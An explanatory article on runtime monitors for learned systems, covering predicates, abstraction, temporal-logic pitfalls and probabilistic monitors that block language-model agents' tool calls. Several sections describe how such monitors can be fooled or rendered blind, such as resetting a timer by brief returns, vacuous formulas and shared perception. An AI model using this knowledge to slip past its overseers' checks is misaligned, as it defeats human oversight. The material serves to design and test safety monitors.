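# What Runtime Monitors for Learned Systems Take on Trust: Predicates, Abstractions, Transition Constraints and Safety Properties

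## What does a runtime monitor check, and what must people give it first?

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations of a running system and gives a verdict, or a risk estimate, about a stated property of that system, such as that a drone stays inside its permitted area or that a household robot does not move away from a lit stove. Researchers call the field runtime verification. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues trace the community of that name to a workshop that began in 2001, and add that people in other disciplines had long studied monitoring under other names.

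Runtime monitoring is usually compared with model checking, in which a tool explores, before the system runs, every execution that a model of the system permits. Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* explains why engineers may want both. The real implementation is normally too large to analyse, so the model checker works on a simplified model, and the implementation may behave slightly differently from it. A monitor checks the actual execution as it happens, but gives no information about executions that did not happen.

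### Why learned systems need watching

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training, such as a neural controller in a car or a language-model agent (a language model that carries out tasks by choosing actions and calling tools). Its behaviour depends on what it has learned, whereas the established ways of approving safety-critical software rely on predictability. Goodloe, of NASA, points out in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that DO-178C, the guidance for avionics software, has no provision for systems that do not behave predictably at certification.

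Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add several practical obstacles. Designers put learned components into open environments such as city streets, where nobody can list the situations in advance. A full specification is often missing too, since one reason to train a model is that no one could program the function by hand. Verification methods that already strained at several thousand lines of ordinary code must now work on networks with millions or billions of neurons. Developers of conventional critical software can hope for a program with no faults, but these researchers consider failures in learned models too easy to find for that hope to be realistic. They therefore include observation during operation among the things a safe system needs.

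A monitor avoids many of these obstacles because it can treat the system as a black box, meaning a system that has no reliable model and that people can study only through its executions. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, applies this approach to neural networks in aircraft. One of its example properties is that when the control system commands a climb, the altitude must start to rise within three seconds. A monitor can check this with a record of commands and an altimeter, whether a neural network or hand-written code issued the command.

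There is some practical evidence that a monitor does not need to know how a system chooses its actions. Wang and Wei (2025) used the same monitor, *ProbGuard*, which predicts risk from recorded behaviour, on a household agent driven by a language model and on Apollo, a driving system that mixes neural networks with human-written control logic. But people must still describe the world in which the system acts and define danger in terms that a program can evaluate.

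### The stove example

Wang and Wei illustrate this with an example. A user asks a household agent to prepare dinner while the user answers the phone. The agent turns on the stove to boil water, then receives a second task, such as fetching a package from the front porch, and leaves the kitchen while the water heats. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the danger grows over time as the pot boils dry.

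The safety rule is that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for T minutes or more while the stove is on. T is ten in the story. Three predicates are enough to write the rule down, a predicate being a yes-or-no statement about the concrete state (the full values of the variables available at one moment):

- *stove_on*: the stove is on;
- *agent_in_kitchen*: the agent is in the kitchen;
- *elapsed ≥ T*: the agent's time outside the kitchen has reached T minutes.

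Three yes-or-no statements have eight possible combinations.

| stove_on | agent_in_kitchen | elapsed ≥ T | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | Agent in the kitchen, nothing cooking |
| yes | yes | no | Agent attending the stove |
| no | no | no | Agent briefly away, stove off |
| yes | no | no | Agent briefly away, stove on |
| no | no | yes | Agent away for a long time, stove off |
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **Unsafe** |
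| no | yes | yes | Impossible if the clock resets when the agent returns |
| yes | yes | yes | Impossible if the clock resets when the agent returns |

Only one combination is unsafe. The property "never unsafe" is then

$$\psi = \mathbf{AG}\,\neg(\textit{stove\_on} \wedge \neg\textit{agent\_in\_kitchen} \wedge \textit{elapsed} \geq T).$$

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", **A** means "on every possible path into the future" and **G** means "at every moment along it". If the clock is designed to reset to zero as soon as the agent re-enters the kitchen, the combinations in the last two rows of the table can't occur, and an expert can remove them, leaving six. Wang and Wei prune infeasible combinations in this way.

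### From the kitchen to a verdict

Suppose T is ten and the agent has been on the porch for six minutes with the stove on. The table below follows that moment from the world to the monitor's output, and then to what happens next.

| Link | At minute six | Who supplies it | Measured, learned or declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | A burner is lit and the agent is on the porch | Nobody | None of these |
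| Sensors | Stove reading "on", position "porch", clock 6:00 | The engineers who equip the home and the agent | Measured |
| Concrete state | All available variables with their values | Software that gathers the readings | Measured, sometimes with learned estimates |
| Predicates | The three yes-or-no statements | Domain experts | Declared |
| Abstract state | Stove on, agent out, time below T | The monitor, by evaluating the predicates | Computed |
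| Model of transitions | Which abstract states can come next, and how often they do | Experts for the first part, recorded runs for the second | Declared and learned |
| Safety property | "Never unsafe" | Domain experts | Declared |
| Verdict | No violation so far, or a probability of staying safe | The monitor | Computed |
| Response | Continue, warn the agent, or stop it | Whoever deploys the system | Declared |

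People make more choices in the measured links than the word "measured" suggests. Bartocci and colleagues use the term instrumentation for the machinery that carries information from the system to the monitor, and they treat choosing what to record as part of writing the specification. In Goodloe's experience at NASA, this stage often caused delays and sometimes stopped progress. Closed hardware can hide a variable needed to check the property, or a sensor may report positions in the wrong coordinate system. A monitor that samples values at intervals can also miss a change between two samples.

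The concrete state also does not always come from sensors independent of the system. In the driving version of ProbGuard, Wang and Wei take the vehicle's speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to other vehicles from Apollo's own localization and perception modules. The monitor therefore treats part of the watched system's output as evidence about the world.

The abstraction is the step from concrete to abstract state, and it discards almost everything. At minute six the monitor holds three truth values. None of them records how much water is left in the pot or whether another person is standing at the stove.

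Some monitors only evaluate the property on each new state, so they have no model of transitions. Others use a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state from the present state alone. Experts first write transition constraints, which are rules for which abstract states can follow which. Recorded runs then supply the transition frequencies.

Designers need to think about the monitor's response as carefully as the property it checks, and the response cannot always be to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robot safety published in July 2026, notes that an immediate halt can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. The survey also recommends that designers set a deadline for each response, since an alarm that arrives after the last chance to act safely is of little use.

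### Reporting, blocking and predicting

Monitors differ in when they act on what they read. The simplest kind only reports violations. In *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), the monitor takes in events from a black-box system and outputs a verdict without changing the execution. In the kitchen, such a monitor would raise the alarm at minute ten, when the agent has already broken the rule. The alarm is still useful for testing and records. It can also protect people if the rule leaves a margin before real harm, because another component can act within that margin. In the Simplex architecture, which Goodloe takes as the pattern for such protection, a violation switches control to a simpler, more conservative controller that steers the system into a safe state.

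Other monitors check each action the system proposes before it is executed, and block those that would break a rule. The taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, calls a monitor's reaction active when it affects the execution, which includes blocking and milder interference. Blocking is poorly suited to the stove rule. The agent breaks that rule by letting too much time pass, not by leaving the kitchen or picking up a package, so at minute ten there may be no action to block. An expert could substitute a stricter rule, "do not leave the kitchen while the stove is on", but that would also forbid a trip of thirty seconds.

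A predictive monitor estimates risk while there is still time to act. At minute six it computes the probability that the run will stay safe from the present abstract state, and it intervenes if that probability is below an alarm threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. ProbGuard is a predictive monitor. Wang and Wei contrast it with earlier rule-based monitors for language-model agents, which they call reactive because they detect a violation only once it has happened or is about to. With correct inputs, a reporting monitor raises the alarm only after a real violation, but a predictive monitor will sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to turn back. A predictive monitor also needs the model of transitions, which a reporting monitor can do without.

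Designers often mix these kinds, for instance by using a prediction to decide whether to block. Bartocci and colleagues warn that researchers do not agree on the difference between "runtime verification" and "runtime monitoring", so a product's label doesn't reliably show what it does.

### True, false and inconclusive

A system may run indefinitely, but at any moment a monitor has only a trace, the finite sequence of states or events observed so far. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) puts the difficulty, the observations are finite prefixes of infinite behaviour. The standard solution is to allow three verdicts, which *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines by looking at every way in which the trace could continue:

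- **true**, if all continuations satisfy the property;
- **false**, if all continuations violate it;
- **inconclusive**, written "?", in every other case.

For the stove, the monitor's verdict starts as "?" and becomes false at minute ten. It stays false even if the agent then runs back and turns off the gas, because the property was that the unsafe state never occurs. This makes it a safety property, which *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, defines as a property for which every violating execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.

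Without a model of the system, a monitor can never return "true" for "never unsafe", because however well the agent has behaved, some conceivable continuation contains a lit stove and an absent agent. If the monitor raises no alarm for a year, it has returned "?" (inconclusive) all year. (Some other kinds of property can leave a monitor at "?" forever, whatever happens.) A predictive monitor replaces the "?" with a probability.

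Assumptions about the system can allow a monitor to give a stronger verdict. In a toy example from Bollig, the system takes some number of uneventful steps, then produces either an error or a harmless event called *r*, and after that takes only uneventful steps. The property is that no error ever occurs. Once the monitor observes *r*, it can return true, because the model rules out any later error. Without the model, the same observation supports only "?". The part of the verdict about the future therefore rests entirely on the description of the system that somebody supplied.

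In the kitchen, an expert could similarly declare that the stove cannot come on again once the gas valve is locked for the night, and add a predicate for the lock. The monitor could then return true at bedtime, provided that the unsafe state had not already occurred. If a child can undo the lock, that verdict is unjustified, and nothing in the trace up to bedtime would have revealed the mistake.

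### What the guarantee promises

Runtime monitors guarantee a correct verdict only if the inputs people supply are correct. In Bollig's definitions, "true" means that the property holds on every execution of the assumed system that fits the observations. A predictive monitor has a weaker guarantee, typically that the estimated probability is within a stated error of the correct one with a stated confidence, but this also depends on correct inputs. The guarantee is still conditional without a system model. Bollig's account of classical monitoring allows the system to behave in any way, but assumes that the observer can fully observe every proposition in the formula.

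The condition can fail in practice, even though it is easy to satisfy on paper. If the stove sensor sticks at "off", the monitor evaluates *stove_on* as no, applies the formula correctly, and reports no violation while the pot burns. The guarantee has not failed, because it does not cover a faulty sensor. Goodloe similarly argues that monitoring can protect an aircraft system that engineers cannot otherwise assure, "but only if the RV itself can be trusted" (RV being runtime verification).

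People must also trust the monitor's own code. Bartocci and colleagues count monitors as part of the trusted computing base, the components whose correctness the rest of the system depends on. They note that developers usually generate the code automatically from the formula for this reason. This reduces translation mistakes, but any mistake in the formula carries over into the code.

What remains are the trust assumptions, things that the monitor uses as true without checking them. For a predictive monitor in the kitchen they are:

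- the definition of "unsafe", and the formula that expresses it;
- the three predicates, with the code that evaluates them;
- the abstraction, which is to say the decision that every other detail may be ignored;
- the transition constraints;
- the sensor readings, and the recorded runs that supply the probabilities;
- the alarm threshold θ and the response to an alarm.

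## Who decides what counts as unsafe, and can people check the formula?

The monitor does not check the experts' definition of "unsafe" or their formula, so a mistake in either affects everything it reports. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not coding errors.

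### Three ways for a property to be wrong

The expert may have left out a harm. The stove rule covers only an agent that is outside the kitchen. If the agent washes dishes in the kitchen for forty minutes while the pot boils dry, the monitor raises no alarm, even though the formula matches what the expert meant and the monitor evaluates it correctly. An agent that enters the kitchen for one second every nine minutes also avoids the alarm, because each visit resets the timer.

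In other cases the expert has the right rule in mind but writes down a different one. The stove formula began with **AG**, but a monitor observes a single run, so **G** alone is enough here. If the expert leaves out the **G**, the formula applies only to the first moment. The agent usually starts in the kitchen with the stove off, so the monitor returns "true" on its first reading and stops checking, whatever happens afterwards.

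A formula can also hold trivially because its trigger never occurs. Take this rule for a self-driving car:

$$\mathbf{G}\,((\textit{red} \wedge \textit{amber}) \rightarrow \neg\textit{moving}).$$

The formula means that whenever the signal shows red and amber together, the car is not moving. British traffic lights show that combination just before green, but American ones do not, so in an American city the formula holds on every trace, even if the car drives through a plain red light. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. The stove rule in the kitchen can also hold vacuously. If the expert forgets the ¬ in front of *agent_in_kitchen*, the rule forbids only a combination that the resetting clock already makes impossible, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

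All these mistakes can occur even when every predicate reads the world correctly.

### Errors in writing temporal logic

The formulas above belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how yes-or-no facts change along a run. Apart from **G** it has three common operators:

- **F** x: x holds at least once, now or later;
- **X** x: x holds in the next state;
- x **U** y ("x until y"): y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before it.

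Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Their study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered one another's questions, and the researchers kept the questions that exposed the most misconceptions. They gave a refined set to 57 students the following year, to 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The subject was always simple, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Two of the researchers developed a scheme for classifying the wrong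 answers, and they agreed closely in a final test (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91).

When participants wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out a **G**. In every round, each writing question got at least one answer with a **G** missing. Other participants put the right condition at the wrong moment, or assumed that a light keeps its state unless the formula changes it. An expert who assumed the same of a stove might write **F** ¬*stove_on* for "the stove gets turned off", but a flame that goes out for one second and relights also satisfies that formula.

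"Until" also caused trouble. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about a tutoring program based on these misconceptions, compares a reading of "x until y" in which x may continue after y arrives with one in which x has to stop. The logic uses the first, so an expert who writes *stopped* **U** *green*, believing it makes the car move off at green, will get no alarm if the car sits through the whole green phase.

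An even more common mistake was to forget that **U** requires y to arrive eventually. Half of the 57 students made it when reading formulas, and so did nine of the eleven who spoke aloud. It matters much less for a monitor than a missing **G**. During a run, *stopped* **U** *green* can be judged violated only if the car moves before green, so the verdicts are the same with or without the requirement. They differ only if someone evaluates a finished recording, where the requirement makes a car still waiting at a broken signal count as a violation.

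Finished recordings also pose a difficulty because some tools interpret LTL over endless traces and others over finite ones. On an endless trace, **G X** *red* means red is on from the second state onwards. In the usual finite version, no trace can satisfy it because the last state has no next state. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) surveyed people on both versions in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three rows below come from the 2022 paper and the others from the 2024 one.

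| Respondents | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course about finite-trace logic, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on that course, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logic | 20% | 34% |
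| 31 embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 respondents from the same class, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The question sets differed, so comparisons between groups are rough, but every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The symposium figure is striking because leading researchers in temporal logic attended, but only eleven respondents said they knew the finite-trace version, and the organisers allotted fifteen minutes for the survey. In the 2022 study, the instructions let students check a formula's syntax but not its meaning. These are therefore error rates for first drafts, and an engineer with time and good tools should do better.

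### Can a reader judge a finished formula?

People who did not write the formula, such as a safety officer or the kitchen's owner, often have to approve it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check formulas written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities. STL predicates compare a signal with a number, and each **G** or **F** has a time window, so a rule can require something to happen within ten minutes.

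Sixty-two adults took part, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case had a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules that limited how the blue team could move. Blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red agents. Participants could answer that the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), that no plan could obey them, or that some permitted plan would lose. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants earned more for correct answers.

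Participants judged a mean of 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. They preferred the English version but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty.

Accuracy rose modestly with familiarity with formal methods (rank correlation 0.28), but scores varied a good deal among participants who knew the methods. Those participants were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments on another specification language, Z, in which years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than type of training did.

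Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted rules that allowed blue to lose. They were usually right about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about these. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of a monitor could make the same mistake by trying the formula on a few ordinary evenings, seeing sensible verdicts, and approving a rule that misses a dangerous run.

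In the 2024 follow-up, Hurley and colleagues tested whether making examples would help. Their 55 participants judged rules for a similar game. Two groups had to construct runs before answering, either three winning runs to call the rules valid or one losing run to call them invalid. For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the rules. That group scored 67%, the group without feedback scored 66%, and a control group that did not have to construct runs scored 62%. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about fifteen people per group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Scores were higher than in 2023, but this isn't evidence of progress because the test had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

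The bias towards accepting bad rules did not clearly reappear in the follow-up, where accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rules were valid. However, Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed the trace judgements from the 2022 LTL surveys, and the work on Z had reported it earlier. Both STL experiments used an artificial game and many novices, so their percentages do not transfer directly to safety engineers. The results still count against the assumption that people can see what a formula permits just by reading it.

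### When a language model writes the formula

A language model can take over writing specifications, the task people did worst in the surveys. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes using models as assistants that may suggest predicates, extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions, but should not approve the result. It calls for checking that every generated specification has correct syntax and consistent types, is satisfiable (at least one behaviour can meet it), is linked to a stated requirement, and agrees with observed behaviour.

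These checks are sensible, but the mistaken formulas from the kitchen and the road would pass many of them. The stove rule without its **G** has correct syntax and is easy to satisfy. The red-and-amber rule agrees with every recorded journey in an American city. Comparing rules with observed behaviour mainly exposes those that are too strict, because they raise alarms on ordinary runs. It exposes rules that are too lax only if the recordings include runs that somebody has labelled unsafe. Linking a formula to a requirement helps when a person reads both, but nobody can trace a formula to the dishwashing hazard if no requirement mentions it.

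For the same reason, an error rate for machine-written formulas is hard to interpret without knowing how the formulas were judged. If they are compared with a reference formula, one that repeats a mistake in the reference counts as correct. If a person reads and approves them, the score depends on a kind of judgement that participants in the capture-the-flag experiment made poorly. Adding a fluent English explanation may not help much, because English text did not improve accuracy in that experiment.

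### Properties that one trace cannot settle

A formula can be exactly what the expert meant and still be useless to a monitor. "Whenever the stove is on, it is later turned off" looks like a reasonable rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{stove\_on} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\textit{stove\_on}).$$

The monitor can never return "false", because the stove may still be turned off no matter how long it has been on. It can never return "true" either, since someone may later turn the stove on again and leave it on. The expert can fix the rule by adding a deadline. If the stove must be turned off within sixty minutes, a monitor can report the violation when the hour is up.

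Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, prove the point for a similar property, that an event *r* occurs only finitely many times. If a monitor accepts after a finite trace, *r* could still keep occurring forever, which would make the acceptance wrong. If it rejects, *r* might never occur again, which would leave the total finite and make the rejection wrong.

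Monitors can check some properties only in part. For example, an expert might require that the stove is never left unattended for ten minutes and that dinner is eventually served. A monitor can report a violation of the first requirement, but it can never establish that dinner will not be served. Aceto and colleagues show that published definitions differ on whether such properties count as monitorable, so they grade properties by what a monitor can guarantee. The weakest useful guarantee is a verdict on at least one possible run, and a much stronger one is detection of every violation. A tool that accepts a formula may provide only the weak guarantee, so buyers should ask which one they are getting.

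Other properties concern what a system *could* do, but a single run shows only one possibility. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection from its starting state. Showing a violation takes two runs, one that begins with a query and one that begins by closing the connection.

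Several runs may still not be enough to establish a breach if the conflict comes later. For example, a rule might forbid any state from which the server could either answer a query or allocate memory. In one run, the server receives a query and then answers it. In another, it receives a query and then allocates memory. These runs do not establish a breach unless the same event always leads to an equivalent state, because the server may have reached different states after the query. Somebody has to supply that assumption, and it is doubtful for an agent whose language model picks its outputs partly at random.

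Checking a secrecy rule also requires comparing runs. For example, to find out whether an agent's messages to visitors depend on the owner's alarm code, someone has to compare runs with different codes.

### Testing a written property

The argument for expert-written properties is that other people can examine them. An engineer can run the stove formula over old recordings, an auditor can ask why T is ten minutes, and the expert can correct the rule in one place. A neural network that outputs a danger score has no list of rules that someone could check for a missing hazard. Siu and colleagues accept that formal specifications may help people understand a system, but they dispute the claim that such formulas are readable as they stand. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability, and none had tested it on people other than its own authors.

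People are much better at judging one trace at a time. In the 2024 surveys, students on the finite-trace course got only 2 to 3% of those questions wrong and the symposium respondents 8%, although the embedded-systems students still missed 20 to 27%. A review can make use of this by replacing the question "does the rule cover every danger?" with a series of concrete runs:

| Run | Should there be an alarm? | Stove rule | Stove rule without **G** |
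|---|---|---|---|
| Agent away for nine minutes, stove on | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| Agent away for eleven minutes, stove on | Yes | Alarm | No alarm |
| Agent away for an hour, stove off | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| Agent in the kitchen for forty minutes beside a dry pot | Yes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Stove on, agent back for one second every nine minutes | Yes | No alarm | No alarm |

The eleven-minute run shows that the **G** is missing. The last two runs show harms that the expert left out, but only if someone thinks to include such runs. Reviewers should fill in the second column before they see any verdicts.

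The choice of runs affects whether people catch a bad set of rules. In the follow-up experiment, participants could approve such a set by producing three genuine winning runs, and those who misjudged invalid rules tended to give examples that obeyed them. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate runs that only just satisfy the formula, since those runs are likely to follow a rule but miss its purpose.

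Some tools already produce examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns driving hazards from a safety standard into STL, describes STL Debugger, a program that lets users write a formula, look at example signals and revise. Its users reported that it helped even people with a background in logic, though this is their impression and not a measured gain. *Tempus fugit* (2026) instead presents a game that teaches players temporal logic on traces that grow as they play. The 2022 study offers a little evidence that clearer notation helps. Students had misread an operator named "after", and when Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", their data suggested an improvement.

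Trivial formulas are easier to catch, because a program can count how often the trigger has occurred. If *red* ∧ *amber* has never been true in a year of driving, the rule has had no effect. A count of zero doesn't always mean the rule is wrong, though, since a rule about fires should rarely be triggered. A tester can simulate the rare event, for example by leaving a virtual agent on the porch with the stove on, and check whether the alarm goes off. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders put in, so if simulated pots never boil dry, washing dishes for forty minutes with the stove on will look harmless.

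Independent review has the best chance of finding an omitted harm, because a fire officer or the parent of a toddler knows dangers that the programmer does not. The wording of the request may matter, since a reviewer asked only to confirm that a formula is right may stop at the first run that looks fine. Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid. Both they and Hurley's team also suggest using reviewers trained to find loopholes, such as auditors and lawyers, though neither team has tested this. One participant in the follow-up used a similar method unprompted, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules would stop it. A reviewer of the stove rule could likewise look for ways a fire could start without setting off the alarm.

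## Do the predicates mean what their names say?

An expert who writes *stove_on* means that a burner is lit, but the program evaluates it by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. The result matches the expert's meaning only while the sensor works and the threshold suits the stove. A predicate that relies on a camera is even further from its name, because a trained network has to interpret the image. "No pedestrian ahead" means only that the network reported none.

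### One missed pedestrian, two failures

Among the driving rules that Wang and Wei use to explain ProbGuard is one about setting off at a green light:

$$\mathbf{G}\,((\textit{green} \wedge \textit{no\_vehicle} \wedge \textit{no\_pedestrian}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,100]}\,\textit{moving}).$$

If the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, the car must exceed half a metre per second within ten seconds (100 control cycles). The predicate *no_pedestrian* is true when the car's software counts zero pedestrians with priority. ProbGuard reads that count from Apollo, the driving system it monitors.

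Suppose Apollo's perception misses a person on the crossing. The planner relies on the same data, so it treats the road as clear and moves the car forward. The three conditions evaluate to true and the car is moving, as the rule requires, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the car stayed where it was, the monitor would eventually report a violation, even though moving would endanger the pedestrian.

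The countdown starts as soon as the three conditions hold together, and only movement ends it. If the software loses the pedestrian for a single cycle and then finds them again, a car that rightly waits for twelve seconds still breaks the rule. If the software instead reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the conditions don't hold, and the car can sit at a green light without an alarm for as long as the false report lasts.

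Perception errors also distort predictions. In one simulated left turn, Wang and Wei's model gave a slow-moving car a 47.15% risk of collision when no road user with priority was ahead and 56.78% when one was. The chances of staying safe are about 53% and 43%. With the alarm threshold θ at 0.5, the monitor intervenes only in the more dangerous state. If perception misses the other road user, the monitor looks up the wrong state and does not intervene.

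Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables both a system and its safeguard. A monitor with shared perception is still worth having, because it can catch a planner that accelerates towards a pedestrian whom the software has correctly detected. But it can't serve as an independent check on perception. Wang and Wei discuss the Markov assumption and the limited number of recorded runs as threats to their results, but not errors in perception. Their driving tests are therefore little evidence of how the monitor would perform when Apollo misses something.

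### Predicates with probabilities

One remedy is to assign probabilities to uncertain predicates instead of treating them as certain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that handle confidential data. Its monitor intercepts each tool call before it runs, works out the state it would lead to, and blocks the call if the risk of breaking the policy is too high. The policy is written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from given ones. Some of the given facts, such as "this message contains confidential information", come from a classifier and carry a probability.

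In their example, a user gives an agent unreleased revenue figures for a code-named project, then asks in a second message for a press release based on the figures, to be ready for an investor call. The agent tries to send the material to an external service, which the policy forbids if the material depends on any message with confidential company information. Because the wording is ambiguous, the classifier gives the first message a risk of 0.45 and the second 0.25.

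A conventional monitor needs a yes or no for each message. With a threshold of 0.5 both answers are no, and the monitor allows the call. But the policy is broken if *either* message is confidential, and the chance of that is higher than either figure alone. How much higher depends on how the two risks are related:

| Relation between the two risks | Chance that at least one message is confidential | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
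|---|---|---|
| The second is confidential only when the first is | 0.45 | Allow |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 | Block |
| Never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | Block |

The two classifier scores are consistent with any combined probability from 0.45 to 0.70. Most earlier tools for probabilistic rules assume independence and would give 0.59. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use the highest value consistent with the scores, unless someone supplies information about the correlation. For instance, if an engineer knows that the two risks are positively correlated, the top of the range falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

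When a policy is broken only if several things go wrong together, the risk is highest when those failures tend to coincide. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, and the tool leaves confidential data behind 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, the chance of both passes failing would be 1%. But a tool that misses an unusual account number on the first pass will probably miss it on the second, so the true chance may still be 10%.

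Another of their examples has both patterns. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The agent redacts A, with a failure rate of 0.1, then merges the result with B and sends it to an outside company. Redacted A is still sensitive only if A was sensitive *and* the redaction failed, so the probability is at most 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if redacted A *or* B is, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three events are independent, the probability is 0.272. A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the worst case and permit it if it assumed independence.

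### Where the bounds come from

The probabilities themselves need evidence. For a tool such as a redactor, Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose running it on N examples with known answers and counting the failures, k. They then take an upper confidence limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

$$u = F_{\beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; N-k).$$

Here $F_{\beta}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, and 1 − α is the confidence level. When there are no failures, the formula reduces to 1 − α^(1/N). A tool that passes all 100 tests could still fail 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 tests without a failure.

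The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test set. A redactor tested on typed contracts may do far worse on scanned handwriting, and the bound would not reflect this. People have to choose representative examples and label them correctly, so users must now trust the test data instead of the predicate. The method also assumes that attackers cannot change the failure rates.

### Computing the worst case, and testing it

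A computer can in principle find the worst case exactly. It lists every way of marking the facts true or false, removes those that contradict the rules, and assigns the rest the probabilities that make a violation as likely as possible within the known bounds. But each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so this soon becomes too slow for a monitor.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They can still express every rule this way, because they first break it into steps that combine at most two facts. This shortcut, a semidefinite program, allows some sets of values that no real distribution could produce, so its answer can be higher than the true worst case but never lower. A monitor that uses it may block an action needlessly, but it won't allow one that the exact calculation would block.

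The comparison of methods covered 197 shell command sequences from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark, leaving out tasks too large for the exact calculation. The results below are for a risk threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Intercode: violations blocked | Intercode: blocks that were justified | ATBench: violations blocked | ATBench: blocks that were justified |
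|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each predicate | 70% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 70% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A "violation" here is an action whose exact worst-case risk exceeds the threshold, whether or not it leaks anything. A method that can never underestimate the worst case must block all of these, so the 100% in the last row only confirms a theorem. The researchers also generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates at random, so the results don't show how many real leaks the shortcut or Praline would prevent. They do show that the shortcut rarely blocks too much and is fast. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, against 1.0 and 7.2 for Praline. On a third set of tasks,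 about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline, at 1.9 seconds against 0.3.

Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In a further test, the researchers declared all the input files in the Intercode tasks positively correlated and set the risk threshold at 0.2. Only 61% of the independence method's blocks were justified, compared with 98% of their own method's. If sensitive files tend to occur together, a merged file is less likely to contain one than it would be if the files were independent.

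A cautious bound makes the monitor more restrictive as a run gets longer. Suppose an agent merges twenty files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one file is sensitive is 64%. In the worst case it is 100%, because if no two files are ever sensitive together, the twenty risks simply add up. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that on long runs their bound can reach 1 even when every individual risk is small. The monitor would then block everything or keep asking the user for permission, and users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading.

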